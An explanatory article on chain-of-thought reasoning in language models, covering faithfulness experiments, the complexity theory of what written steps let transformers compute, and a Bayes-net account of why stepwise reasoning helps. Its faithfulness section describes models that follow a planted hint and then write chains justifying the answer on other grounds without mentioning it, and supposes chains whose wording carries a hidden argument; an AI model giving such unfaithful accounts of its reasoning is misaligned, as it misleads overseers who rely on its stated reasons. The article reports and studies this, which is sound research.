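# What written chains of thought do when AI systems plan and form hypotheses

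## What a chain of thought is, and what it would mean for it to affect the answer

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. On a word problem, it usually contains the intermediate calculations. On a planning task, it may list subgoals, options and reasons for rejecting some of them. Models that write at length before answering do better on mathematics, programming and other hard problems than similar models that answer immediately. The text reads like a record of how the model reached its answer.

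Researchers disagree about how much of that record to believe. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that the method improves accuracy, but that the text need not match what happens inside the model and much of it can be deleted without harm. In the same article, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares the text to the mumbling people do to jog their memories, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would. The dispute is partly about what happens inside the network as it produces the text.

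### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the end of the sequence, and the process repeats. Each run of the network, which yields one token, is called a forward pass.

The network is a stack of layers. Each layer has a vector (a list of numbers) for every token position, and these vectors are the network's hidden states. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model that Jia and Mu examined in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers in each vector. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer below, and an operation called attention lets the vector at one position include information from earlier positions. The top layer's vector at the last position determines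 the probabilities for the next token.

A model has a fixed number of layers, so if it must answer in one pass, it can perform only as many successive operations for a hard proof as for a trivial sum. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model perform more of them, because the result enters at the first layer in every later pass and all the layers can work on it. Hidden states from earlier positions also stay available, but each one feeds only the layers above its own, so a result from the top layer can return to the first layer only as a written token.

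In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After seeing a similar question with only its answer, the model replied 27, which is wrong. When the sample question came with a worked solution, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Writing down the 3 may well have turned a two-step problem into two one-step problems, but the example doesn't prove that it did.

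### From scratchpads to reasoning models

The practice began with training. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the training text showed that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. The models trained on sums of up to eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one had some success, which increased with model size.

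Wei and colleagues then showed that eight worked examples in the prompt were enough to get a large model to do this without special training. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Smaller models produced fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. The instruction "Let's think step by step" alone also turned out to elicit a chain.

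A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts and adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

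Four months later, DeepSeek-AI (2025) published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1*. The reward for one version, R1-Zero, gave equal weight to whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was between the proper tags. It did not depend on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew steadily to thousands of tokens, sometimes mixing English and Chinese. When the company later added a reward for keeping to one language, the text became easier to read, but performance fell slightly.

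This training method favours text that comes before right answers, whether or not the text truthfully describes how the network found them. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains. Outsiders can't easily check this in the strongest systems, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of their reasoning models. Much of the detailed evidence therefore comes from smaller, open models and may not apply to the strongest ones.

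### Two routes from the question to the answer

The question can affect the answer by two routes. In the text-mediated route, the question affects the written chain of thought, which in turn affects the answer. In the direct route, the question affects the answer without going through the chain. The direct route exists because the pass that produces the answer has both the question and the chain in its input, and nothing forces the network to use the chain.

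An experimenter can measure the two routes by pairing one question with the chain written for another. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, give the example of a model that must say whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. In its chain, the model writes that one is a god of the sea and the other a god of fire. For a second question, about Poseidon and Neptune, it writes that both are gods of the sea. If the answer to the Vulcan question changes to yes when it is paired with the Neptune chain, the effect came through the text. Pairing the Neptune question with the Vulcan chain tests the direct route in the same way.

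Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, apply the same idea to hints. Let *x* be a multiple-choice question and *x*ₕ the same question with an added remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. Let *c* and *c*ₕ be the chains that the model writes in the two cases, and *p*ₕ the probability it gives to the professor's option. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

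$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over questions. The direct effect adds the hint and keeps the old chain. The indirect effect keeps the hint out and swaps in the chain that the hint produced.

Models use both routes, in widely varying proportions. On grade-school mathematics, Paul and colleagues found an indirect effect of 56 percentage points of accuracy for ChatGPT and a direct effect of 1 point. For GPT-4 on the same problems, the effects were 21 and 30 points. Those models are old, but newer work also finds a mixture. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) describes "bypass regimes", in which a model writes a plausible chain but its answer barely depends on it, and reports that larger models do not reliably depend more on their chains. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found that the same internal features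 had similar causal effects whether the model wrote out its reasoning or answered directly, which suggests that the same information can often reach the answer by either route.

The hidden states at each position of the chain depend on the question as well as on the words written so far, so a network can do useful computation there that doesn't show in the words. The word "direct" can mislead because, in an experiment that holds the words fixed, the direct route includes this computation.

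### When a single step has an effect

The same logic applies to one line of a chain. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had an open reasoning model from OpenAI add three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the chain runs 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. Suppose the experimenter changes the 511 at the start of the second sum to 611 and lets the model continue. If the model writes 641, its result depended on the changed number, but if it still writes 541, the result came from somewhere else.

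A written step is causally effective if altering it changes the answer in the way the step's content implies. The change must match the content because almost any garbling can disrupt the model's reasoning, so a changed answer alone is little evidence of what the step was for. A step is epiphenomenal if the model's processing produces it but it has no effect on the answer.

When Kang and colleagues altered steps in the chain of thought, the model's next number reflected the change 39.3% of the time, averaged across the steps. Even at the last step, where the model only had to copy the final sum, it gave the altered number about half the time and the original otherwise.

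A step may affect the answer in an ordinary run even if altering it in a test leaves the answer unchanged, so the remaining cases are not necessarily all epiphenomenal. First, models often correct the alteration. When the experimenters let the model continue freely, it explicitly corrected the altered number in 73% of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand. The altered text had changed what the model did next, even though the answer stayed the same. Second, the alteration may itself cause the network to use a different mechanism. Kang and colleagues found signs of this using activation patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with those from another. Changes made in the middle layers affected the output far more often than changes made in early layers.

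A sensible system would sometimes ignore a corrupted step. The LessWrong essay *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* imagines a person whose voice a machine has taken over. She hears herself say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then regains control just in time to name the main language of Paris. She should say "French", even though it contradicts the words before it. So when a model ignores a bad step on an easy question, this may show only that it already had the answer. Consistent with this, Jia and Mu find that the harder a task is for the model, the more often it follows a corrupted step to a wrong answer.

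### Effect, faithfulness and correctness

Three properties of a chain of thought are separate: whether it affects the answer, whether it faithfully reports the process behind the answer, and whether its steps are correct. Discussions often confuse them, partly because researchers use "faithfulness" in two senses. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) defines it as the extent to which the stated steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model used, and Lanham, Chen and colleagues use it similarly in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Paul and colleagues, however, use it for how reliably a model uses its steps, which concerns the text's effect on the answer. The first sense is more useful because it leaves a separate word for each property.

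*The case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that a chain of thought's effect on the answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for the chain to be faithful. A network might settle an easy question in one pass and then write an accurate account of how it did so. The same computation would have produced both the answer and the account, so editing the account would not change the answer. Conversely, a chain might openly give one reason for an answer while its wording carried a different, hidden argument to later passes. The text would then determine the answer but give the wrong reason for it.

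Correctness can also vary independently of the other two. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model received chains whose steps were all correct but whose last line stated a wrong answer. The model gave that wrong answer in 63% of 500 trials. With the last line removed, it was right 58% of the time, and with the question alone, 6%. The text therefore had a very large effect and its steps were sound, but the answer was usually wrong because the model followed the last line instead of the steps before it. Faulty chains can also lead to right answers, as they did for two of the 50 right answers that Wei and colleagues checked by hand.

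The most disputed case involves hints. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) describe models that switch to the hinted option and then write a chain that justifies it on other grounds, without mentioning the hint. The usual test counts a chain as unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer. By that test, at least 80% of the chains in Zaman and Srivastava's main experiments were unfaithful. Yet in every combination of model and task in those experiments, the professor's hint still had an indirect effect on the answer through chains that never mentioned him.

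Zaman and Srivastava argue that many such chains are incomplete, since no short text can list everything that went into a decision. They measured how often at least one of 16 sampled chains mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint, the rate was close to 90% for one small model but below 50% for two others. When the hint was buried in metadata or visual marks, sampling more chains made little difference. "Incomplete" therefore describes only some of the cases well. These figures are also rough, because the automated judge that looked for mentions of the hint had a precision of only 36%. And a chain that leaves out the professor doesn't explain why the model chose option B, whether or not we call it incomplete.

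### Three accounts of why the text helps

Writing a chain of thought changes three things at once: the words in the input, the path of the hidden states, and the amount of sequential computation the network performs. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) turns these into three rival explanations for why a model does better with a chain than without one. The apple example can show how they differ.

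On the text account (Wang's H2), the meaning of the written steps determines the answer. If we change the 3 in the apple chain to a 5, the model should answer 11. Editing the text should change answers more reliably than any other intervention, and the model should settle on an answer only when the text reaches it.

According to the hidden-state account (H1), the reasoning happens in the sequence of hidden states, and the text is a partial and sometimes inaccurate record of it. If this is right, researchers should often find the 9 in the hidden states before it appears in the chain, or even when it never appears there. Altering those states should change the answer even if the words are missing or wrong.

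On the computation account (H0), any extra serial computation could replace a chain of thought. For the same amount of computation, the model should gain about as much from writing meaningless text, or from sampling many answers and taking a vote.

Early evidence seemed to count against the computation account. Wei and colleagues prompted models to write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, and the models were about as accurate as when they answered directly. The same was true when they wrote the chain of thought after the answer. But those models had not been trained to use dots, and later work with such filler tokens has had more success on some tasks.

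Wang favours hidden states as the default working hypothesis, though not as a final verdict. Part of the case is that hidden states can reveal whether an answer will be right before the relevant words appear, and that researchers have improved reasoning by adjusting hidden states without any written chain. But text can influence an answer only through hidden states, so showing that hidden states matter does not show that the words don't. Wang's most useful test addresses this objection by comparing the effect of corrupting the text while preserving the critical hidden states with the effect of disabling those states while preserving the text. Disabling the states lowered scores by about 5 points more than corrupting the text did on ordinary arithmetic problems, but corrupting the text lowered them by about 2 points more on problems that made a visible plan part of the task.

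Wang's wider comparison, on three open models with computation held roughly equal, gave similar results. Methods that act on hidden states did best on ordinary tasks, methods that act on text did best on tasks that required a visible plan, and methods that simply use more computation did best on tasks that called for search. The margins were 2 to 3 points, and requiring a visible plan partly guarantees that text will matter. Wang also says the default would be overturned if repeated experiments, with computation matched, showed that editing the text changes answers more than editing hidden states does, or that extra computation alone recovers the gains.

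## How written steps let a model compute more

Almost all large language models are transformers, the layered networks with attention described above. Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory or circuitry a problem needs, have worked out how the fixed number of layers limits what a transformer can compute, and how far writing out steps overcomes that limit. Their theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right weights (its adjustable numbers). There are now also some results on whether training finds such weights.

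### Following five cups

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone swaps them two at a time. The question lists the swaps, and the model must say where each cup ends up. With a chain of thought, it can write out the row after every swap:

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| places 2 and 3 | C E B D A |
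| places 1 and 4 | D E B C A |

Each row depends only on the previous row and one swap, so the four-thousandth row would be about as easy to write as the fourth, except that the right swap would have to be found in a longer list.

Without a chain, the model has to get from the list of swaps to D E B C A in one pass. It can't use only the last swap, because which cups that swap moves depends on all the earlier ones. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), information makes at most as many hops in one pass as there are layers. A longer list adds more positions, which the network processes in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

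A network that handled one swap per layer would soon run out of layers. It could do better by combining swaps in pairs. The first two swaps above move the cup in place 1 to place 5, the one in place 5 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1, and the network can work this out without knowing which cups are there. Different positions can combine different pairs at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Four swaps take two rounds and a thousand take ten. But the network still needs another round each time the list doubles, and its number of layers is fixed.

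Some puzzles of this kind have a shortcut. If every move shifted the whole row by some number of places, with cups that fell off one end returning at the other, the network could add up the shifts in any order. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for arbitrary swaps of five cups.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on both kinds of puzzle. In the shift version, the models added numbers and gave the remainder after division by 7. In the other, they combined a series of rearrangements of five objects. A few layers were enough to solve the rearrangements when the models wrote out a chain, but without one, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

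Chains also give a model more to learn from in training, so Li and colleagues trained a third set of models to predict the intermediate results without being able to read them back. These models did well on the remainders unless the series was long. They failed on the rearrangements, so on that task, at least, the model needed to read its results back.

### What one pass can compute

Theorists usually measure the power of a single pass by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can run in parallel, so depth measures how long the computation takes when there is enough hardware to run them all at once. Each input length *n* has its own circuit, and theorists look at how size and depth grow with *n*.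 In the three classes below, size can grow polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

- **AC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate can have any number of inputs.
- **TC⁰** also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These let a circuit count, and TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting of whole numbers.
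- **NC¹** allows the depth to grow in proportion to log *n*, but AND and OR gates have only two inputs each. The method of combining swaps in pairs puts the cup problem in NC¹.

Without a chain of thought, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. The theorem covers softmax attention, the kind that real models use, in which every position the model can see gets some weight. It assumes that the number of bits used to store each number grows no faster than log *n*. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the proof in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Majority gates can average *n* such numbers in constant depth, as can the other operations in a layer be computed. Stacking a fixed number of layers therefore gives another constant-depth circuit.

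If each number has a constant number of bits, the limit drops to AC⁰. Li and colleagues consider this assumption more realistic, because real models use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. But it prevents a model from spreading its attention evenly over an arbitrarily long input, which is why many theorists allow log *n* bits.

Barrington proved in 1986 that a constant-depth circuit can translate any problem in NC¹ into a question about a series of rearrangements of five objects. Any rearrangement takes at most four swaps, so the cup problem, which uses swaps, is just as hard. If a transformer could follow every series of swaps in one pass, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, which most theorists think is false.

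### What chains of different lengths add

A very short chain adds little. If its length grows only as log *n*, an input of a thousand tokens gets a chain of about ten. If each token in the chain is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit can check them all at once and keep the one whose every token matches what the model would have written at that point. Because the number of possible chains grows polynomially with *n*, Li and colleagues could prove that the model stays within TC⁰, or within AC⁰ if precision is constant. (For log *n* bits of precision, their proof covers only fixed-point numbers when the model rounds after every addition.) Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, had proved a looser limit, the class L of problems solvable with working memory proportional to log *n*. They knew of no concrete problem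 on which a chain this short would help.

A chain whose length grows in proportion to the input is enough to solve the cup puzzle. More generally, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a chain of this length lets a transformer imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so the cup puzzle is a machine with 120 states. At each step, the model writes the current state, uses attention to find the next input symbol, and looks up the state that follows.

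Transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, which are the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that can carry out any algorithm. It has a finite set of states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To simulate one, the transformer needs access to the tape's contents, which may be far too long to fit in a vector. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the new state, the symbol the head wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position, then looks up what the head wrote the last time it was there.

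Let *t*(*n*) be the number of tokens in the chain, CoT(*t*(*n*)) the problems that a transformer can solve with that many, and TIME(*t*(*n*)) the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to *t*(*n*). Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The left side comes from the construction just described. The right side holds because a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in turn: there are *n* + *t*(*n*) positions, and each attends to at most that many others. If *t*(*n*) is a polynomial, so is its square, and both sides give P.

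The construction requires some idealised components. Its attention must be "averaging hard" attention, which splits all its weight equally among the positions with the highest score. A position must not attend to itself, and the network must be able to normalise selected parts of a vector, whereas real models normalise the whole vector.

Li and colleagues use a different construction, with softmax attention and constant precision. A chain of *T* tokens can imitate any circuit with *T* gates, with each token recording the output of one gate. Once the model has written a value from deep in the circuit, that value becomes an ordinary input to the next pass, so the circuit's depth no longer matters. However, the weights can be different for each input length. With polynomially many tokens, the solvable problems are those in P/poly, the class that polynomial-size circuits can solve, which contains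 P.

If there is no limit on the chain's length, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine for as long as the machine runs. Early proofs of this assumed unlimited precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that needs only softmax attention and logarithmic precision. The following table summarizes the main results from their survey.

| Tokens in the chain | Bits of precision and type of attention | Problems the model can solve |
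|---|---|---|
| none, or up to order log *n* | constant, softmax | only problems in AC⁰ |
| none, or up to order log *n* | order log *n*, softmax | only problems in TC⁰ |
| order *n* | order log *n*, averaging hard | all linear-time problems, and none that need much more than quadratic time |
| polynomial in *n* | order log *n*, averaging hard | exactly P |
| unlimited | order log *n*, softmax | everything a Turing machine can solve |

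Many polynomial lengths are impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, *n*² is a million tokens and *n*³ is a billion, and Merrill and Sabharwal doubt that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is feasible.

### One long chain against many short ones

A developer limited to a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long chain of thought, or for many short ones and take a vote among their answers. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on a graph problem. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and the one in this problem has two separate, identical parts. The model gets a shuffled list of links, a starting point and two possible targets, and must say which target is in the same part as the start.

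They prove that one chain of polynomial length can solve this problem, but that a majority vote over polynomially many constant-length chains does hardly better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that TC⁰ does not contain all of L. A constant number of passes stays within TC⁰, and the vote adds only one majority gate, so the whole procedure is still a constant-depth circuit.

To study chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues switch to a simpler model, in which each step of the chain reveals the neighbours of one point. If the two parts are simple paths of length *L* with randomly numbered points, *L* − 1 steps are always enough to find the answer. With (*L* − 2)/2 steps or fewer, the chance of being right is exactly one half. Voting can't improve on that, because none of the chains contains any information about the answer.

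The exponential gap comes from a second design, the bridge graph. It is a row of *d* sections, each with a short route of length *l* and a detour of length 2*l*. The model has no advance information about which route is short. If it explores outward from the start, slightly more than 2*ld* steps nearly always suffice. If its budget is clearly below 1.5*ld*, it has to pick the short route by chance in more than half of the sections, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially as *d* grows. A vote among short chains would therefore need exponentially many chains in *d* to be right two thirds of the time. This holds even for budgets well above *ld*, the length of the shortest path.

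Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with dead ends added. Some models were trained on full records of a search, including wrong turns, some on paths with the wrong turns removed, and some on only the shortest path. On graphs of depth five, the models trained on full searches always produced a valid route to the right target. Those trained on paths without wrong turns did so 11% of the time, and those trained on shortest paths never did. The shortest-path models had been trained to write a route that they could not compute in so few steps, and on graphs of various depths they succeeded about as often as random turns would. Sampling many chains from these models and keeping any that were correct helped only as much as repeated guessing would.

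Three open models of 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. Their accuracy was close to chance without a chain, noticeably better at about a thousand tokens, and very high with long chains. Voting across chains helped only once each chain was long enough to be somewhat useful on its own. Beyond that length, adding more chains often improved accuracy more than lengthening them for the same amount of compute. However, the graphs were designed to make short chains fail, and nobody has proved that real transformers are as limited in how far they can trace paths as the simplified model assumes.

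### How long a chain has to be

The theorems above imply that for any problem outside TC⁰, the length of the chain must grow faster than log *n*. For an input of a thousand tokens, this still leaves a wide range for the minimum length, from about ten tokens to a thousand.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain lengths for transformers with "unique hard" attention, where each attention head looks at only one position. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists the main results. The chain's length must grow at least in proportion to *n* for finding a median, for multiplication, and for parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s). For deciding whether one point can be reached from another in a directed graph without cycles, it must grow at least as fast as the number of links times the logarithm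 of the number of points. Amiri and colleagues also give chains whose lengths are within a logarithmic factor of these minimums.

These results depend heavily on the type of attention. Parity and multiplication are both in TC⁰, and an averaging head can count the 1s in a string at once, whereas a head that attends to one position at a time can't. But Amiri and colleagues point to evidence that real transformers also need written steps for such problems, so a trained model may not solve a problem in one pass even if the problem is in TC⁰.

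### Which of these limits are proved

The known relations between the classes are

$$\mathrm{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{L} \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

Only the first inclusion is known to be strict. Parity is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰. At constant precision, written steps therefore provably let a transformer solve more problems, including parity at any length, which it can't solve without them. At logarithmic precision, the corresponding claim about the cups depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The result on voting needs only that TC⁰ and L differ, a weaker assumption because L contains NC¹.

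In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta described even the question of whether TC⁰ equals P as open. AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory that autumn, but the following three results leave this one open.

The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports that OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true, takes exponential time. Hundreds of papers had used it to argue that other problems are hard, but the theorems above do not depend on it.

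In November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved that VP ≠ VNP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes this as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result concerns how many arithmetic operations it takes to compute polynomials, and it does not prove that P ≠ NP.

The third result is less relevant than it sounds. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication also contains a proof that Boolean circuits need more than linear size to check whether all the items in a list are different. Researchers had sought a bound of that kind for decades. But a constant-depth circuit can do this check by comparing every pair at once, so the problem is easy in the sense that matters here.

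The same paper's main theorem, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, does bear on a footnote by Merrill and Sabharwal. They show that chains of linear length can't handle every context-free language (roughly, every set of strings defined by nested rules, as with matching brackets) unless a nearly quadratic algorithm exists for the task. The fastest algorithm they cite takes as long as multiplying matrices, now known to take about *n*^2.25 steps, so a nearly quadratic algorithm would have to work another way.

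### What training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal state that their constructions show only that suitable weights exist. A trained model may therefore lack the abilities, but the limits still apply to it, since training can't find weights that don't exist. The limits concern inputs of unbounded length, however. A real model with dozens of layers may well follow a dozen swaps in one pass, and then we can't tell from the theorems whether it used the rows it wrote down.

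*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, can train a one-layer transformer to solve problems like the cup puzzle step by step. In terms of the cup puzzle, the transformer learns to follow a single cup through a series of moves, writing the cup's place after each move. At every step, attention concentrates on the last place written and the next move, and the rest of the layer computes the new place.

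How well the model handles series longer than those it trained on depends on the kind of move. If each move shifts the whole row, only one shift takes a cup from place 2 to place 4, and a model trained on series of one and two moves can handle much longer ones. With arbitrary rearrangements, 24 of the 120 possible moves take a cup from place 2 to place 4. A wrong move elsewhere in the list can then give the right next place, so training does less to focus the model's attention on the right move, and the model handles only series a constant factor longer than those it trained on. Huang and colleagues prove that it can go further by training on its own chains, doubling the length each time, and their experiments agree with both results.

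The proof makes learning easier than it is in practice. The training data contain the correct intermediate places, the two parts of the layer learn in separate stages or under restrictions, and most of the attention weights stay at zero. Reasoning models, however, often get a reward only for the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) covers that case for a task that involves following a chain of links. Again, a model cannot solve the task in one pass if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, but a one-layer model can solve it by writing steps. Several strategies earn a high reward, including some that are long and wasteful. Rewarding the answer alone can still lead the model to work step by step, but only with the right training data.

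Mirtaheri and colleagues saw something similar on their bridge graphs. They sampled new chains from models trained on tidied paths, then trained the models further on the chains that reached the right target. Over four rounds on graphs of depth three, the share of valid chains rose from 21% to 92%. The chains also became longer, and the models began to backtrack from dead ends, although the original examples contained no backtracking.

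For some tasks, theory can also show that a trained model must be using its chain. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that without the content of its chain, a transformer can't be more accurate on a task than the best shallow circuit, however it was trained. If a model exceeds this limit, the content of the chain must have contributed, and the tokens must have built on one another over a number of steps that grows with the input. On cup-type puzzles, small transformers were always right with their chains, at every length tested, but did no better than chance when the experimenters erased the chains.

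This argument applies only to tasks for which someone has worked out the limit of what a model can compute without written steps, and most questions people ask language models aren't like that. It also doesn't require the chain to be readable or faithful. A model could use an arbitrary symbol for each of the 120 possible orders of the cups and follow the swaps just as well.

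## Predicting a variable from evidence it was never seen with

Written steps also help with questions that need very little computation. "What is the climate of France's capital?" takes only two lookups, which should fit into one pass of a large network. Prystawski, Li and Goodman ask why reasoning would help with such a question in *Why think step by step?* (2023). Thinking adds no data about the world, so if it improves a prediction, the model must already have had the information but did not use it when answering directly.

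Prystawski and colleagues argue that written steps help because they let a model chain links found in its training data to connect things that rarely appear there together. For example, a Wikipedia page about France names the capital but usually doesn't describe the capital's climate, while the page about Paris does. A model trained on both pages has good evidence linking France to Paris and Paris to an oceanic climate, but little that links France's capital to a climate directly. Once it has written "the capital of France is Paris", it only needs the link from Paris to an oceanic climate. They call such data local, meaning that each document covers a small cluster of closely related things and the clusters overlap.

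### Three ways to estimate a probability

The conditional probability P(C = *c* | A = *a*) is the probability that a variable C has the value *c* once we know that A has the value *a*. A Bayes net is a diagram of how such variables depend on one another. Arrows connect the variables, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. (The arrows need not stand for causes, and the task here does not involve finding out what causes what.) In the chain A → B → C, A tells us about C only through B, so

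$$P(C=c \mid A=a) = \sum_b P(C=c \mid B=b)\,P(B=b \mid A=a)$$

Someone who has never seen A and C together can still work this out after seeing A with B and B with C.

Let *q* stand for the probabilities that a trained model gives. Prystawski and colleagues compare three ways of using it to estimate C from A. Direct prediction asks for C at once:

$$\hat q_D(c \mid a) = q(c \mid a)$$

In scaffolded generation, the experimenter picks the intermediate variables. Together they must carry all of A's influence on C, or, in the technical term, d-separate A from C. The model draws a value for each in turn, starting with the one nearest to A, and then predicts C. It does this *M* times, and the estimate is the average:

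$$\hat q_S(c \mid a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} q(c \mid a, s^{(k)})$$

where *s*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the set of values drawn in run *k*. In free generation, the model also chooses which variables to write, and keeps going until it names the target. If *z*⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the variables and values it wrote in run *k*, then

$$\hat q_F(c \mid a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} q(c \mid a, z^{(k)})$$

Free generation is the closest of the three to an ordinary chain of thought.

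### The reasoning-gap theorem

The theorem covers a chain of variables Y₁ → Y₂ → … → Y_N, each of which takes values in a finite set 𝒳. The training data contain only neighbouring pairs, so Y₁ and Y₃ never appear together. The model is the *q* that minimises the risk

$$R(q) = H(p,q) + H(u,q)$$

Here *p* is the distribution of the training data and *u* is the uniform distribution over all possible sequences, including those that never occur in training. H(*p*, *q*) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log *q* over data drawn from *p*. The first term is smallest when *q* matches *p*, and the second is smallest when *q* is uniform.

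According to the theorem, scaffolded generation has a smaller squared bias than direct prediction for any two variables that are not neighbours. Bias is the gap between an estimator's average and the true probability.

The proof begins by finding the best *q*. When a risk is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, the distribution that minimises it is a weighted average of the two targets. Both terms apply to neighbours, so for them the model learns a mixture of the true probability *p*_d and a uniform guess:

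$$q^*(Y_{i+1} \mid Y_i) = \lambda_i\, p_d(Y_{i+1} \mid Y_i) + (1-\lambda_i)\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}$$

When two variables are not neighbours, the data term is missing and only the term favouring a uniform distribution remains. Direct prediction therefore gives every possible value the same probability, 1/|𝒳|.

Next, the proof chains the mixtures. Each link passes on a share λᵢ of the true relationship and replaces the rest with a uniform guess. On average, the chained estimate is again a mixture of this form, and its weight λ is the product of the links' weights. Subtracting the true probability and squaring gives

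$$\text{bias}_S^2 = (1-\lambda)^2\left(p_d - \frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\right)^2$$

The second factor is the squared bias of direct prediction. Since λ lies between 0 and 1, the first factor makes the product smaller. (If the true probability happens to be exactly 1/|𝒳|, both biases are zero.)

Suppose A → B → C is a chain of binary variables, and each learned link weights the true conditional distribution 90% and a uniform guess 10%.

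| Probability | Truth | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| B = 1 given A = 1 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| C = 1 given B = 1 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| C = 1 given B = 0 | 0.2 | 0.23 |

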